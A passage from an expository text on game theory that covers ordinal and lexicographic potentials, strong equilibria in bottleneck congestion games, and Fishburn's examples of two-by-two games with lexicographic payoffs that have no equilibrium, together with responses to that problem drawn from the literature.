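2. Let y′ be a larger irrational number and q a fraction between y and y′. From (1, y), player 2 gains by moving to q, player 1 then gains by switching to 0, and player 2 gains again by moving to y′. So P(0, y′) is greater than P(1, y), and all of I(y′) lies above all of I(y).
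3. There are uncountably many irrational numbers, so P would need uncountably many separate intervals, which Debreu's argument rules out.

All these moves are strict improvements, so the game doesn't have a generalised ordinal potential either. This is because player 1's preference between 0 and 1 changes at the fractions. If she always received x, her own choice of 0 or 1, then x + y would be an exact potential. Improving moves would never lead from (1, y) to (0, y′), so the intervals could overlap.

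### An order in place of a number

In this game, the pair (y, player 1's payoff), compared lexicographically, rises with every improving move by either player, which no real-valued P can do. As in the manager's ranking, the first coordinate takes a continuum of values, and the second only has to separate two profiles at each value.

In *A potential approach for ordinal games*, Norde and Patrone (2001) remove the need to assume that strategy sets are countable by letting the potential be a preorder. A preorder is a transitive relation that ranks every profile at least as high as itself but may leave some pairs of profiles uncompared. Voorneveld and Norde's counterexample has a potential preorder, but no assignment of real numbers to profiles preserves its ranking. In any game without weak cycles, one suitable preorder ranks y at least as high as x if players can get from x to y without any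 mover becoming worse off.

This preorder records which moves are improvements, but it may leave most pairs of profiles uncompared and may have no highest profile. The lexicographic pair compares any two profiles. The game above has both rankings but no equilibrium, because player 2 can always choose a larger y.

If player 2 instead chooses y from the closed interval [0, 1], the game has an equilibrium at (0, 1), because player 2 moves to y = 1, which is rational, and player 1 then prefers 0. Players can reach this equilibrium from any profile in at most two moves, and the lexicographic ranking puts it highest. The game still has no real-valued potential, because there are uncountably many irrational numbers between 0 and 1. Kukushkin (2010) points out in *On continuous ordinal potential games* that Voorneveld and Norde's example behaves the same way on a closed interval.

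One of Voorneveld's theorems helps to explain why a real-valued potential is unnecessary here. It shows that a game with a potential has an equilibrium if all players but one have finitely many actions and the remaining player always has a best reply. If that player uses only one chosen best reply to each combination of the others' actions, only finitely many profiles can occur. If none of these were an equilibrium, the players could keep improving forever and would eventually repeat a profile. The proof uses the potential only to rule out this cycle, so the argument also covers games that have no such cycles and no real-valued potential.

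Real-valued potentials can also be poor guides to an equilibrium. In another of Voorneveld's examples, two players choose x and y from 0 to 1. Let

P(x, y) = xy/(x² + y²)³,

with P(0, 0) = 0. Player 1's payoff is y⁵P and player 2's is x⁵P, and both are continuous. The best reply to any positive number is that number divided by √5, so the players' replies shrink towards (0, 0), which is the only equilibrium. Along the way P grows without limit. It is 1/8 at (1, 1), 2 at (1/2, 1/2) and 32 at (1/4, 1/4), but 0 at the equilibrium itself.

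Voorneveld proves that no ordinal potential for this game reaches a maximum. At (0, 0) each player is indifferent between all her actions, so an ordinal potential must give (0, 0) the same value as (1, 0). That value is lower than the value at (1, 1). A generalised ordinal potential need not preserve indifference, so it can give (0, 0) the highest value. Kukushkin notes that the game has a generalised potential that never jumps downwards in the limit, which is enough for it to reach a maximum.

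### The worst facility used

Lexicographic rankings have a more practical use in the bottleneck congestion games of *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2009). The players share facilities, such as the links of a communication network, and each chooses a set of them, such as a route. The cost of a facility depends on who uses it and never falls when more players join. A player's total cost is the cost of her worst facility, rather than the sum over all her facilities as in an ordinary congestion game.

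Harks and colleagues look for strong equilibria, in which no coalition of any size, including a single player, can change its members' actions so that every member gains. An improving move is now a joint change that lowers the cost of everyone in the coalition, so a potential has to fall with every such move.

Suppose three players each choose link A or link B. Link A always costs each user 3. Link B costs nothing with one or two users, but costs each user 2 if all three choose it. If player 1 is on A and the others are on B, the costs are (3, 0, 0). Player 1 gains by moving to B, which changes the costs to (2, 2, 2). This move raises the total cost from 3 to 6, so the total cost is not a potential.

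The sorted lexicographic order handles this move correctly. It sorts each vector's entries from largest to smallest and then compares the vectors lexicographically. Since 3 is greater than 2, (3, 0, 0) ranks above (2, 2, 2), and the move lowers the vector. Swapping costs between players doesn't change the ranking, so (0, 3, 0) ties with (3, 0, 0).

A game has the lexicographical improvement property if some function φ gives each profile a vector of q nonnegative numbers, and every improving move lowers this vector in the sorted lexicographic order. Harks and colleagues prove that every bottleneck game has the property, with the players' own costs as the vector. Consider an improving move by a coalition, and let c be the highest cost of any member before the move. Afterwards every member's cost is below c. If a facility's cost has risen, a member of the coalition must have joined it, so its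 new cost is below c. So players whose cost was c or more have no higher cost than before, and players whose cost was below c still have a cost below c. At least one member's cost has fallen from c, so the sorted vector has fallen.

In a finite game we can turn the vector into a single number by raising each coordinate to a high power M and adding the results. The larger M is, the more the largest coordinate dominates the sum.

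| Players on link A | Costs | Sum of costs (M = 1) | Sum of squares (M = 2) | Sum of fourth powers (M = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | (3, 3, 3) | 9 | 27 | 243 |
| Two | (3, 3, 0) | 6 | 18 | 162 |
| One | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| None | (2, 2, 2) | 6 | 12 | 48 |

Each step down the table is an improving move for the player who leaves A. With M = 2, the sum of squares rises from 9 to 12 at the last step, so its minimum is at a profile that is not an equilibrium. With M = 4, the sum falls at every step and reaches its minimum where all three players use B. This is a strong equilibrium, because anyone who returned to A would have a cost of 3 instead of 2.

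To see how large M must be, suppose the sorted vectors first differ where the old one has a and the new one has a smaller number b. The move removes a^M from the sum and adds at most q copies of b^M. The sum is therefore sure to fall if (a/b)^M is greater than q, which means M > log q/log(a/b). For the move from (3, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 2), this is log 3/log 1.5, or about 2.7, so M = 3 would already be enough. Harks and colleagues also give a simpler bound that covers all the improving moves in a game,

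M > log q × φ_max/ε,

where φ_max is the largest coordinate of any vector and ε is the smallest amount by which a coordinate can fall in an improving move. Here it is log 3 × 3/1, or about 3.3, so M = 4 is the first whole number that the bound guarantees.

A finite game has the lexicographical improvement property exactly when it has a real-valued potential. The vector is useful because it is often easier to find than the potential. It also selects an equilibrium that is fair in the sense that no player's cost can fall without raising the cost of another player whose cost is already at least as high. The total cost of this equilibrium can be high. In the example it is 6, although it would be 3 if player 1 stayed on A. Harks and colleagues prove that in a game with n players, the total cost of the best strong equilibrium is always less than n times the lowest possible total.

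### Demand that players can split

Harks and colleagues then let players split their demand among several routes in any proportions. Each facility's cost now depends on its total load, and a player's cost is the highest cost among the facilities that carry any of her demand.

Suppose player 1 has one unit to send and can divide it between links f and g. Player 2 has 0.2 units and can use only g. The cost of f equals its load, and the cost of g is twice its load. If player 1 sends t units over g, the cost of f is 1 − t and the cost of g is 2t + 0.4. Her best choice is t = 0.2, where both costs are 0.8.

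If she moves there from t = 0.19, the players' costs go from (0.81, 0.78) to (0.80, 0.80). Her own cost falls and so does the sorted vector, but the sum of squares rises from 1.2645 to 1.28. The smallest whole number M for which the sum of Mth powers falls is 40. If she starts from t = 0.199, M has to be at least 386. As her starting point gets closer to her best choice, the remaining gain shrinks towards zero and the required M grows without limit. The bound for finite games fails here because ε has no positive minimum.

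The game still has a potential of another form, player 1's own cost, because player 2 has no choice to make. To show that the problem is more general, Harks and colleagues apply Debreu's result to the sorted order. Sorting does not change vectors whose first coordinate lies between 2/3 and 1 and whose second lies between 0 and 1/3. On these vectors, the sorted order is the ordinary lexicographic order, which no real-valued function represents.

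The game in which player 1 changes her mind at the fractions uses enough of that order to rule out a real-valued potential, though other games might use only a small part of it. Let y run from 0 to 1, and give each profile the vector (3 − y, 1 − player 1's payoff). The first coordinate is never smaller than the second, and every improving move lowers the vector, including any joint move from which both players gain. The game therefore has the lexicographical improvement property.

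Strong equilibria can still exist without a real-valued potential. Harks and colleagues prove that an infinite game with the property has one if φ is continuous and the strategy sets are compact, which for sets of vectors means closed and bounded. A continuous function on a compact set reaches a minimum, so we can minimise the coordinates of φ one after another.

1. The largest coordinate of φ varies continuously with the profile, so it has a minimum. The profiles that attain it form another compact set.
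2. Within that set, the second-largest coordinate has a minimum, and the profiles that attain it again form a compact set.
3. After q rounds, the remaining profiles have the lowest vector in the game. No coalition has an improving move from any of them, because such a move would lead to a lower vector.

Each round uses a real-valued function on a smaller set than the round before, so no single function has to represent the whole ranking. The method can be laborious. Harks and colleagues' algorithm tracks which coordinate is largest in each round, and with q coordinates it may have to compute as many as q! profiles, or 24 when q is 4.

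A single number is enough again if players ignore gains of at most some α > 0. With n players, m facilities and a highest possible cost of c_max, the sum of M-th powers falls whenever a player gains more than α, provided M is at least (2c_max/α + 1) × log(nm). For the two links above, where g could cost as much as 2.4, M = 68 is enough for α = 0.1. Similarly, a small weight on praise was enough when purity was chosen on a grid. Harks and colleagues use the result to prove that approximate strong equilibria exist when costs are bounded, even if the costs are discontinuous.

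### When costs tie

The players' costs may be discontinuous even if every facility has a continuous cost function. Suppose a single player has one unit to send over two links. The first link's cost equals its load, and the second's is always 2. Her cost is 1 if she uses only the first link, but 2 as soon as she sends any amount over the second. So the existence proof cannot simply use the vector of players' costs.

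If every facility's cost strictly increases with its load, the vector of facility costs solves the problem, because it includes unused facilities and so does not jump when a player starts to use one. But this vector can rank profiles wrongly if a facility's cost stays constant as its load increases. Harks and colleagues give an example with two facilities and two players, who each have one unit to send. Facility f always costs 10, and the cost of g equals its load.

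| | Costs of f and g | Pairs (cost, load), highest first |
|---|---|---|
| Both players on f | 10 and 0 | (10, 2), (0, 0) |
| One player on each | 10 and 1 | (10, 1), (1, 1) |
| Both players on g | 10 and 2 | (10, 0), (2, 2) |

The first player to move from facility f to facility g cuts her cost from 10 to 1, and the second cuts hers from 10 to 2. But f costs 10 throughout and each move makes g more expensive, so the sorted vector of facility costs rises both times.

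Harks and colleagues therefore give each facility a pair, its cost and its load, and compare pairs lexicographically. They sort the pairs from highest to lowest and compare the sorted lists in the same way. The highest pair falls from (10, 2) to (10, 1) and then to (10, 0), so both moves now lower the list. Every other improving move lowers it too. After such a move, every member of the coalition pays less than the highest cost any of them paid before. If the facility that had that highest cost still costs the same, none of them can still be using it, so its load has fallen.

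The pairs vary continuously with the players' choices, and a more involved version of the minimisation shows that some profile has the lowest list. A strong equilibrium therefore exists in every bottleneck game with splittable demand and continuous cost functions that never fall as load increases.

In general, no real-valued function can represent the ranking of these pairs. If one facility's cost equals its load and another's is twice its load, a cost of c corresponds to a load of c on the first and c/2 on the second. Each of uncountably many cost levels then has two different pairs, as in the waterworks.

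### Equilibria from preferences alone

All the players in these bottleneck games have real-valued costs. In *Ordinal Games*, Durieu, Haller and colleagues (2007) study games in which each player ranks profiles by a weak order that a utility function need not represent. These games can therefore include a player like the manager of the waterworks.

A best-response potential ranks profiles so that each player's best replies are exactly the actions that lead to the highest-ranked profile, given what the others do. They show that a game has such a potential if and only if it has no best-response cycle, in which players move only to best replies, at least one gains, and they end up where they started.

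In an infinite game, this does not guarantee an equilibrium. In an example of Kukushkin's, two players each choose a point on a circle. Player 1 wants to be as close as possible to player 2, who wants to be ahead of player 1 by a fixed angle that is an irrational fraction of a full turn. If the players take turns giving best replies, they move around the circle forever without repeating a profile, and the game has no equilibrium.

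Durieu and colleagues show that equilibria exist in games where actions reinforce each other. Roughly, this means that if a player gains by raising her action when the others choose low actions, she also gains by raising it when they choose high ones. Under certain compactness and continuity assumptions, such a game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium. The café game is a simple example if we count C as a higher action than B, and its highest and lowest equilibria in pure actions are then the two meeting points.

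Kukushkin proves that a game without improvement cycles has an equilibrium if the strategy sets are compact and any improving switch remains an improvement at all profiles close enough to the original one. Suppose there were no equilibrium. Every profile would then have an improving switch that also worked throughout some neighbourhood of it, and by compactness finitely many of these neighbourhoods would cover all the profiles. The players could therefore go on improving for ever using only finitely many actions, so they would eventually repeat a profile and complete a cycle. Kukushkin also shows that from any starting point players can get as close as they like to an equilibrium in finitely many improving switches. The proof uses no utility function and does not require preferences to be transitive.

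The condition on nearby profiles is sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. The game in which player 1's preference changes when y is rational violates the condition, because every irrational y has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but the version with y from 0 to 1 still has an equilibrium.

Other existence theorems allow improvement cycles but require convex strategy sets, so that a mixture of two strategies is also a strategy. Philip Reny proved such a theorem in 1999 for players with discontinuous payoffs. Harks and colleagues report that Ron Banner and Ariel Orda used it to find Nash equilibria, though not strong ones, in bottleneck routing games with splittable demand. In 2013 Reny extended this work to players whose preferences are given by weak orders instead of utility functions. Guilherme Carmona and Konrad Podczeck then allowed preferences to be arbitrary binary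 relations, including complete but nontransitive ones.

Roughly, these theorems replace the continuity of payoffs with a condition on preferences: at any profile that is not an equilibrium, players must have improvements that survive small changes in the profile. If preferences also satisfy a convexity condition, a fixed-point argument shows that an equilibrium exists. Players may not reach it by improving step by step. Kukushkin describes a game with continuous payoffs and a single equilibrium, in which players who start far enough away never come near it, whatever improving moves they make. These players each get at least 1/3, but would get 0 at the equilibrium.

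Lexicographic preferences can easily violate the condition on small changes. If a player's first coordinate is tied and she gains only in the second, a slight change in another player's action can break the tie and turn her gain into a loss. For this reason, even a two-by-two game can lack an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

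## A two-by-two game with ranked payoffs and no equilibrium

In 1950 John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number. If players instead compare vectors of expected payoffs lexicographically, an equilibrium may not exist, even in a game with two players and two actions each.

### Lotteries over three outcomes

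Suppose a customs inspector seizes weapons, cigarettes or nothing on a given night. She ranks lotteries over these outcomes by the probability of seizing weapons and uses the probability of seizing cigarettes only to break ties. Her utility vectors are (1, 0) for weapons, (0, 1) for cigarettes and (0, 0) for nothing. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) gives a ranking of this kind as a simple example of preferences that violate the Archimedean axiom.

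The axiom requires some mixture of weapons and nothing to be worse than getting cigarettes for certain. But a lottery that yields weapons with probability α and nothing otherwise has the expected vector (α, 0), which ranks above (0, 1) even if α is one in a million.

No real-valued function represents her ranking of the lotteries, for the same reason as in the waterworks example. When two lotteries give the same probability, below 1, of seizing weapons, the chance of seizing cigarettes breaks the tie, as praise did at every level of purity.

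### Hausner's theorem

The inspector's preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy the independence axiom. By Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem, as stated in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), a ranking of lotteries has these three properties if and only if a linear lexicographic utility represents it. "Linear" means that a lottery's utility vector is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' vectors. If the Archimedean axiom also holds, one coordinate is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

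The idea behind the theorem is to compare improvements. Suppose x is better than y, and s is better than t. A person can weigh the improvement from y to x against the improvement from t to s by choosing between two lotteries:

εx + (1 − ε)t and εy + (1 − ε)s.

Choosing the first lottery over the second means accepting a chance 1 − ε of having t instead of s in return for a chance ε of having x instead of y. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) treats the improvement from t to s as infinitesimal relative to the improvement from y to x if the person prefers the first lottery for every positive ε. If neither improvement is infinitesimal relative to the other, the two are comparable.

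Two improvements belong to the same class if a large enough chance of either one outweighs a small enough chance of the other, so real numbers can measure the improvements within a class. The classes have a strict order of priority, and each becomes one coordinate of the vector. Fishburn (1971), in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, used such classes to derive Hausner's theorem more simply. The inspector has two classes. Going from nothing to weapons and going from cigarettes to weapons are in the first, and going from nothing to cigarettes, which is infinitesimal relative to both, is in the second.

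In ordinary expected utility theory, only the unit and the zero of the scale are arbitrary. In a lexicographic utility, we can also add any multiple of one coordinate to a later one without changing the preferences it represents. For example, the vectors (1, 5), (0, 1) and (0, 0) represent the inspector's preferences just as accurately as the original ones. A lottery with probabilities w of weapons and c of cigarettes now gets (w, 5w + c). Lotteries that tie on w also tie on 5w, so c still decides between them. We can't add a multiple of the cigarette coordinate to the weapons coordinate, because cigarettes could then outweigh a small chance of weapons.

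### Sequences of events, incomplete rankings and infinite lotteries

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to an agent that experiences a sequence of events. Their motive is AI safety, where a critical safety requirement might have to take priority over all other goals. They add an axiom called memorylessness. If the same event comes before two lotteries over future sequences, it must either never affect the agent's preference between them or always make the agent indifferent, as an event that ends the process would. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

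u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here r(e) is a vector of rewards, and Γ(e) is a matrix that works like a discount factor. It has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above the diagonal, unless e makes the future irrelevant, in which case all its entries are zero. The formula holds because the agent ranks continuations the same way before and after e, and two lexicographic utilities that give the same ranking can differ only by multiplication by such a matrix and addition of a vector.

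They also consider a single disaster so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Two coordinates are enough if preferences among safe lotteries satisfy the Archimedean axiom. The first is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is expected utility with the disaster counted as 0. For example, a future with a 10% risk of disaster and a utility of 2 otherwise has the vector (−0.1, 1.8). If an event with a reward of 5 comes first and there is no discounting, the vector becomes (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 1.8) = (−0.1, 6.3).

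A single agent loses little by giving up the Archimedean axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, and diagonal entries of Γ below 1, some fixed, non-random rule is optimal from every starting state. The same is true with ordinary rewards. By contrast, an agent that maximises one reward subject to a limit on another may need to randomise, and its best rule may depend on where it starts.

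Shakerinava and colleagues state both Hausner's theorem and their own with a finite number of coordinates. This is correct for finitely many outcomes, but there are infinitely many possible sequences of events. Suppose the only event is a bell ringing, and an agent first maximises the probability of at least one ring, then the probability of at least two, and so on. This ranking satisfies all the axioms. It is memoryless because an extra ring at the start only puts a 1 at the front of each list of probabilities. But the value of each further ring is infinitesimal relative to that of the one before, so no finite number of coordinates is enough.

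McCarthy and colleagues allow infinitely many coordinates and infinite sets of outcomes, and they don't require the ranking to be complete. They keep the independence axiom and prove that any transitive ranking satisfying it can be represented by a family of lexicographic utilities. One option is at least as good as another if and only if it ranks at least as high under every utility in the family.

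For example, suppose a customs office prefers one lottery to another only if both the inspector and a colleague who puts seizing cigarettes first prefer it. The office prefers seizing either weapons or cigarettes to seizing nothing, but it can't rank the two seizures against each other.

McCarthy and colleagues argue that incompleteness gives a further reason to doubt the Archimedean axiom. The axiom is equivalent to another common continuity condition for complete rankings that satisfy independence. For incomplete rankings, the two conditions together imply that if x is comparable with y and y with z, then x is comparable with z. Typical examples of incompleteness violate this, because a person may be able to compare each of two goods with having neither, but not compare the two goods with each other.

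Russell considers lotteries with countably many outcomes and extends independence to infinite mixtures, so replacing the components of an infinite mixture with better ones must improve the mixture. This rules out a lottery that is better than each of its own prizes, as in the St. Petersburg paradox. Replacing every prize in such a lottery with the lottery itself should be an improvement, but the result would be the same lottery.

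Russell proves that preferences satisfy this stronger axiom exactly when they have a lexicographic utility whose coordinates are bounded and form a well-ordered, possibly transfinite, list. The preferences of the agent with the bell satisfy the axiom, but those of an agent for whom each ring was infinitely more important than all the earlier ones would not.

### The inspector and the smuggler

Because much of expected utility theory holds without the Archimedean axiom, game theorists expected game theory to hold without it too. Robert Thrall, writing in the same 1954 volume as Hausner, concluded that "non-Archimedean utilities are perfectly satisfactory for game theory". Robert Aumann repeated this view, as did Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In *On the Foundations of Game Theory* (1972), Fishburn admitted that he had believed it too, and disproved it with a two-by-two game.

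In a version of that game with our inspector as player 1, a smuggler (player 2) lands weapons at the north dock or cigarettes at the south dock. The inspector watches one dock and seizes the cargo if it arrives there. The game is zero-sum, so the smuggler's preferences are the reverse of hers. He first minimises the probability that she seizes weapons, then the probability that she seizes cigarettes. The table shows her payoffs.

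| | Smuggler: north | Smuggler: south |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector: north** | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Inspector: south** | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

If she goes north with probability a and he goes north with probability p, her expected payoff is

u(a, p) = (ap, (1 − a)(1 − p)).

The best replies form a cycle:

1. If p is greater than 0, the inspector has some chance of seizing weapons in the north and none in the south. Her only best reply is a = 1.
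2. If a = 1, or if a is any other positive number, the smuggler avoids all risk to the weapons only by choosing p = 0.
3. If p = 0, there are no weapons to seize, so the inspector goes south for the cigarettes and a = 0.
4. If a = 0, the weapons are safe at either dock. The smuggler saves the cigarettes too by choosing p = 1, which leads back to the first step.

In an ordinary game, randomising can stop such a cycle because each player can make the other indifferent. Here the inspector expects (p, 0) in the north and (0, 1 − p) in the south. These vectors are equal only if p is both 0 and 1, so she is never indifferent. The same holds for the smuggler, who compares (a, 0) with (0, 1 − a). Neither player has a reason to mix, and no pair of pure actions is an equilibrium, so the game has no equilibrium.

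The inspector also has no maximin strategy, which is one with the best possible guarantee. If a is positive, the smuggler's most damaging reply is p = 0, which leaves her with (0, 1 − a). She can therefore guarantee (0, 0.9) with a = 0.1 and (0, 0.999) with a = 0.001. But if she lowers a to 0, he goes north and she gets (0, 0). She needs a positive chance of going north to keep him in the south, but any smaller positive chance would guarantee her more.

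The smuggler does have a minimax strategy, p = 0, which minimizes the most the inspector can get. It limits her to (0, 1), while any positive p lets her get (p, 0), which is worse for him. The players can come close to an equilibrium. At a = 0.001 and p = 0, the smuggler is making his best reply, and the inspector could gain only 0.001 in the second coordinate by changing her strategy.

### Where Nash's proof breaks

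Nash's proof looks for a profile that is a best reply to itself. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) sets out a version that uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees such a profile under three conditions:

- The set of mixed-strategy profiles is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex.
- The best replies to each profile form a non-empty, closed and convex set.
- Best replies have a closed graph. If a sequence of profiles converges and a sequence of best replies to them converges too, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the profiles.

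Fishburn's game meets all of these conditions except the closed-graph condition. The inspector's best reply is to go north when p is 1/2, 1/10, 1/100 and so on, but south at the limit, p = 0. The smuggler's best reply also jumps, from south for every positive a to north at a = 0.

The payoffs are continuous in a and p, but the lexicographic order can reverse in the limit. If p = 1/n, the inspector gets (1/n, 0) in the north and (0, 1 − 1/n) in the south, so the north is better for every n. As n grows, these vectors converge to (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the south is better. Nash's proof relies on the fact that if every term of one convergent sequence of real numbers is at least as large as the matching term of another, the same is true of their limits. *Distribution-Valued Games* points out that this fails for the lexicographic order.

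### Security strategies without an equilibrium

Some of the ordinary theory of zero-sum games still holds. Fishburn proves that if an equilibrium exists, each player's strategy in it is a security strategy, meaning a maximin strategy for player 1 and a minimax strategy for player 2. If there are several equilibria, pairing player 1's strategy from one with player 2's strategy from another gives another equilibrium, and both players are indifferent between all of these equilibria.

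In an ordinary finite zero-sum game, the converse also holds, so any pair of security strategies is an equilibrium. Fishburn's second game shows that this fails with ranked payoffs. Suppose both docks now receive equally important cargo. The inspector first maximises her chance of being at the right dock and breaks ties by preferring the north dock. The smuggler's preferences are again the reverse of hers.

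| | Smuggler: north | Smuggler: south |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector: north** | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| **Inspector: south** | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Her expected payoff is now (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p), a). If she chooses one dock even slightly more often, the smuggler can land at the other and bring her chance of a seizure below 1/2. Her only security strategy is therefore a = 1/2, which guarantees her (1/2, 1/2). Similarly, his only security strategy is p = 1/2, which holds her to at most (1/2, 1).

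In an ordinary zero-sum game these two values would be equal, but here they differ in the second coordinate. If both players use their security strategies, the inspector can gain by always going north, because her chance of a seizure stays at 1/2 and she is always at her preferred dock. Any equilibrium must consist of security strategies, and these are the only ones, so the game has no equilibrium.

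Fishburn also gives a two-by-three game with three-coordinate payoffs in which neither player has a security strategy. Each player can keep improving their guarantee by moving toward a limiting strategy, but loses it at the limit, as the inspector did in the original game. Fishburn concludes that game theory without the Archimedean axiom seems "rather barren".

### Which equilibria survive

Many games with ranked payoffs do have equilibria. *Pair-valued bi-matrix games and lexicographic equilibrium strategy profiles* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a test for two-player games in which each payoff is a pair of numbers. A strategy profile is an equilibrium if and only if it is an equilibrium of the game that uses only the first number in each pair, and neither player can raise their expected second number by switching to an action that ties for best in that game.

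Suppose each player in the café game also has a second payoff, such as the quality of the coffee. Both meeting points remain equilibria, because a player who switched cafés alone would get a lower first payoff. The mixed equilibrium remains an equilibrium only if the probabilities that equalize the two cafés' expected first payoffs also equalize their expected second payoffs.

Games whose only equilibrium is mixed are therefore the most vulnerable to losing it when a second payoff is added. The first payoffs in Lahiri's example are those of matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each side with probability 1/2. The row player also gets a second payoff of 1 for the second row and 0 for the first. The mixture gives her a second payoff of 1/2, but the second row alone gives her 1 with the same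 first payoff, so the game has no equilibrium, whatever the column player's second payoffs are.

Lahiri also uses ranked payoffs to choose between equilibria in games like the café game. One participant becomes the "dominant player" and gets a new first payoff of 1 for one action and 0 for the other, while the original payoffs become second payoffs. If the row player in the café game gets 1 for going to C, she goes there regardless of what the column player does. The column player's best response is to go there too, so meeting at C is the only equilibrium. But this removes the coordination problem by giving her a reason to go to C that is unrelated to meeting anyone.

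### A small weight on the second payoff

Another response is to replace the ranked payoffs with a weighted sum. If cigarettes count for d times as much as weapons, with d between 0 and 1, the inspector's expected payoff in Fishburn's original game becomes

ap + d(1 − a)(1 − p).

She is indifferent between the docks if p = d(1 − p), and the smuggler is indifferent if a = d(1 − a). The game therefore has one equilibrium, a = p = d/(1 + d).

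Every d in this range ranks the three outcomes correctly, but the equilibrium depends heavily on which d we choose. The last column of the table shows what the inspector could achieve by always going north while the smuggler kept to his equilibrium strategy.

| d | a = p | Chance of seizing weapons | Chance of seizing cigarettes | Chance of seizing weapons if she always goes north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
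| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.008 | 0.826 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.0099 |

An inspector who put weapons first would go north in every row. As d approaches 0, the equilibrium approaches a = p = 0, where both players go south. This is not an equilibrium of the ranked game either, because the smuggler would switch to the north. In Fishburn's second game, a weight of d on the second payoff gives the equilibrium a = 1/2, p = (1 − d)/2. As d approaches 0, this equilibrium approaches the pair of security strategies, which is not an equilibrium of the ranked game.

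Turrini (2018), in *Endogenous games with goals*, uses a similar method for artificial agents that care first about reaching a goal and only then about costs. Turrini notes that games with truly lexicographic preferences may have no Nash equilibrium, and instead gives each outcome that meets the goal a finite bonus, large enough to rank it above every outcome that does not. The agents then have ordinary expected utilities, but the size of the bonus also determines how much risk of missing the goal an agent will accept to reduce its costs, which the original ranking of outcomes did not specify.

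### An infinitesimal weight

The formula a = p = d/(1 + d) still works if d is an infinitesimal ε, provided that players may also use infinitesimal probabilities. The smuggler goes north with probability ε/(1 + ε). The inspector then expects ε/(1 + ε) from going north and ε × 1/(1 + ε) from going south. These are equal, so the inspector is indifferent. The smuggler is indifferent for the same reason, so this is an equilibrium.

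*On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2021) explains why this works in general. Nash's theorem is a statement in first-order logic, and any such statement that holds for the real numbers also holds for the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitesimals. Every finite game with hyperreal payoffs therefore has an equilibrium, though its mixed strategies may need hyperreal probabilities.

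How anyone could play such a strategy is unclear. Rass and colleagues find an infinitesimal probability difficult to interpret as a frequency, because it is smaller than one in any finite number of trials, and they leave open whether a subjective interpretation would work. If the players in Fishburn's game round their probabilities to the nearest real number, both go south for certain, which is not an equilibrium.

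The infinitesimal weight also changes the inspector's preferences, but only for lotteries with infinitesimal probabilities. It makes her indifferent between an infinitesimal chance of weapons and an almost certain seizure of cigarettes. If she applied her strict priority to infinitesimal probabilities too, she would go north for every positive p, and the cycle would return. So the equilibrium requires her to accept trade-offs at infinitesimal probabilities that she rejects at all real ones.

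### Redefining equilibrium

Rass and colleagues prefer to keep real probabilities and change the definition of equilibrium. They work on security, where a defender may want to make the worst losses as unlikely as possible before considering smaller ones. Each payoff is a probability distribution, and players compare the probabilities of the most extreme result first. The following zero-sum game, which they take from earlier work, has three possible results. Each cell shows the probabilities of the highest and middle results, in that order. The row player tries to maximize these pairs lexicographically, and the column player tries to minimize them.

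| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.3) |
| **Row 2** | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.2) |

If only the top-ranked payoff mattered, the only equilibrium would be for both players to choose each action with probability 1/2, which gives the row player (0.3, 0.2). But the row player can switch to row 1 and get (0.3, 0.25), so the ranked game has no equilibrium.

Rass and colleagues point out that this switch is risky if the game continues, because the column player can respond with column 2, which cuts the probability of the highest result from 0.3 to 0.1. They therefore define a "lexicographic Nash equilibrium" as a profile in which any player who deviates to improve one payoff gives the opponent a way to reduce a more important one. Under this definition, the equal mixture is an equilibrium.

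They acknowledge that such a profile need not be a Nash equilibrium. In Fishburn's original game, their definition accepts the profile in which both players go south. The smuggler could save his cigarettes by going north, but the inspector could then follow him and seize the weapons. This threat might deter him if they met every night, but if they choose only once and at the same time, the inspector can't react, and he would do better to go north.

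*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* (2022) argues that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium of this kind. The proof finds the strategies that are optimal for the most important payoff, restricts the players to these strategies for the next payoff, and so on. In Fishburn's original game, the smuggler can then choose only the south, and the inspector goes there too.

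However, the resulting strategies are best replies only among those that remain, and the first round removed the smuggler's better reply. The paper also describes the result as a fixed point of best replies, but its formula for best replies does not restrict players to the remaining strategies. Taken literally, the formula defines ordinary lexicographic best replies, which have no fixed point in the paper's example.

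Learning may also fail to lead players to an equilibrium. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the other's past actions. With ordinary payoffs, these frequencies converge to equilibrium strategies in every finite zero-sum game. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* shows that this can fail with ranked payoffs. In Fishburn's original game, if the smuggler has landed in the north even once, the inspector goes north every night from then on, because the past frequency of northern landings stays above 0. He responds by landing in the south every night, where she never catches him.

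### Refinements

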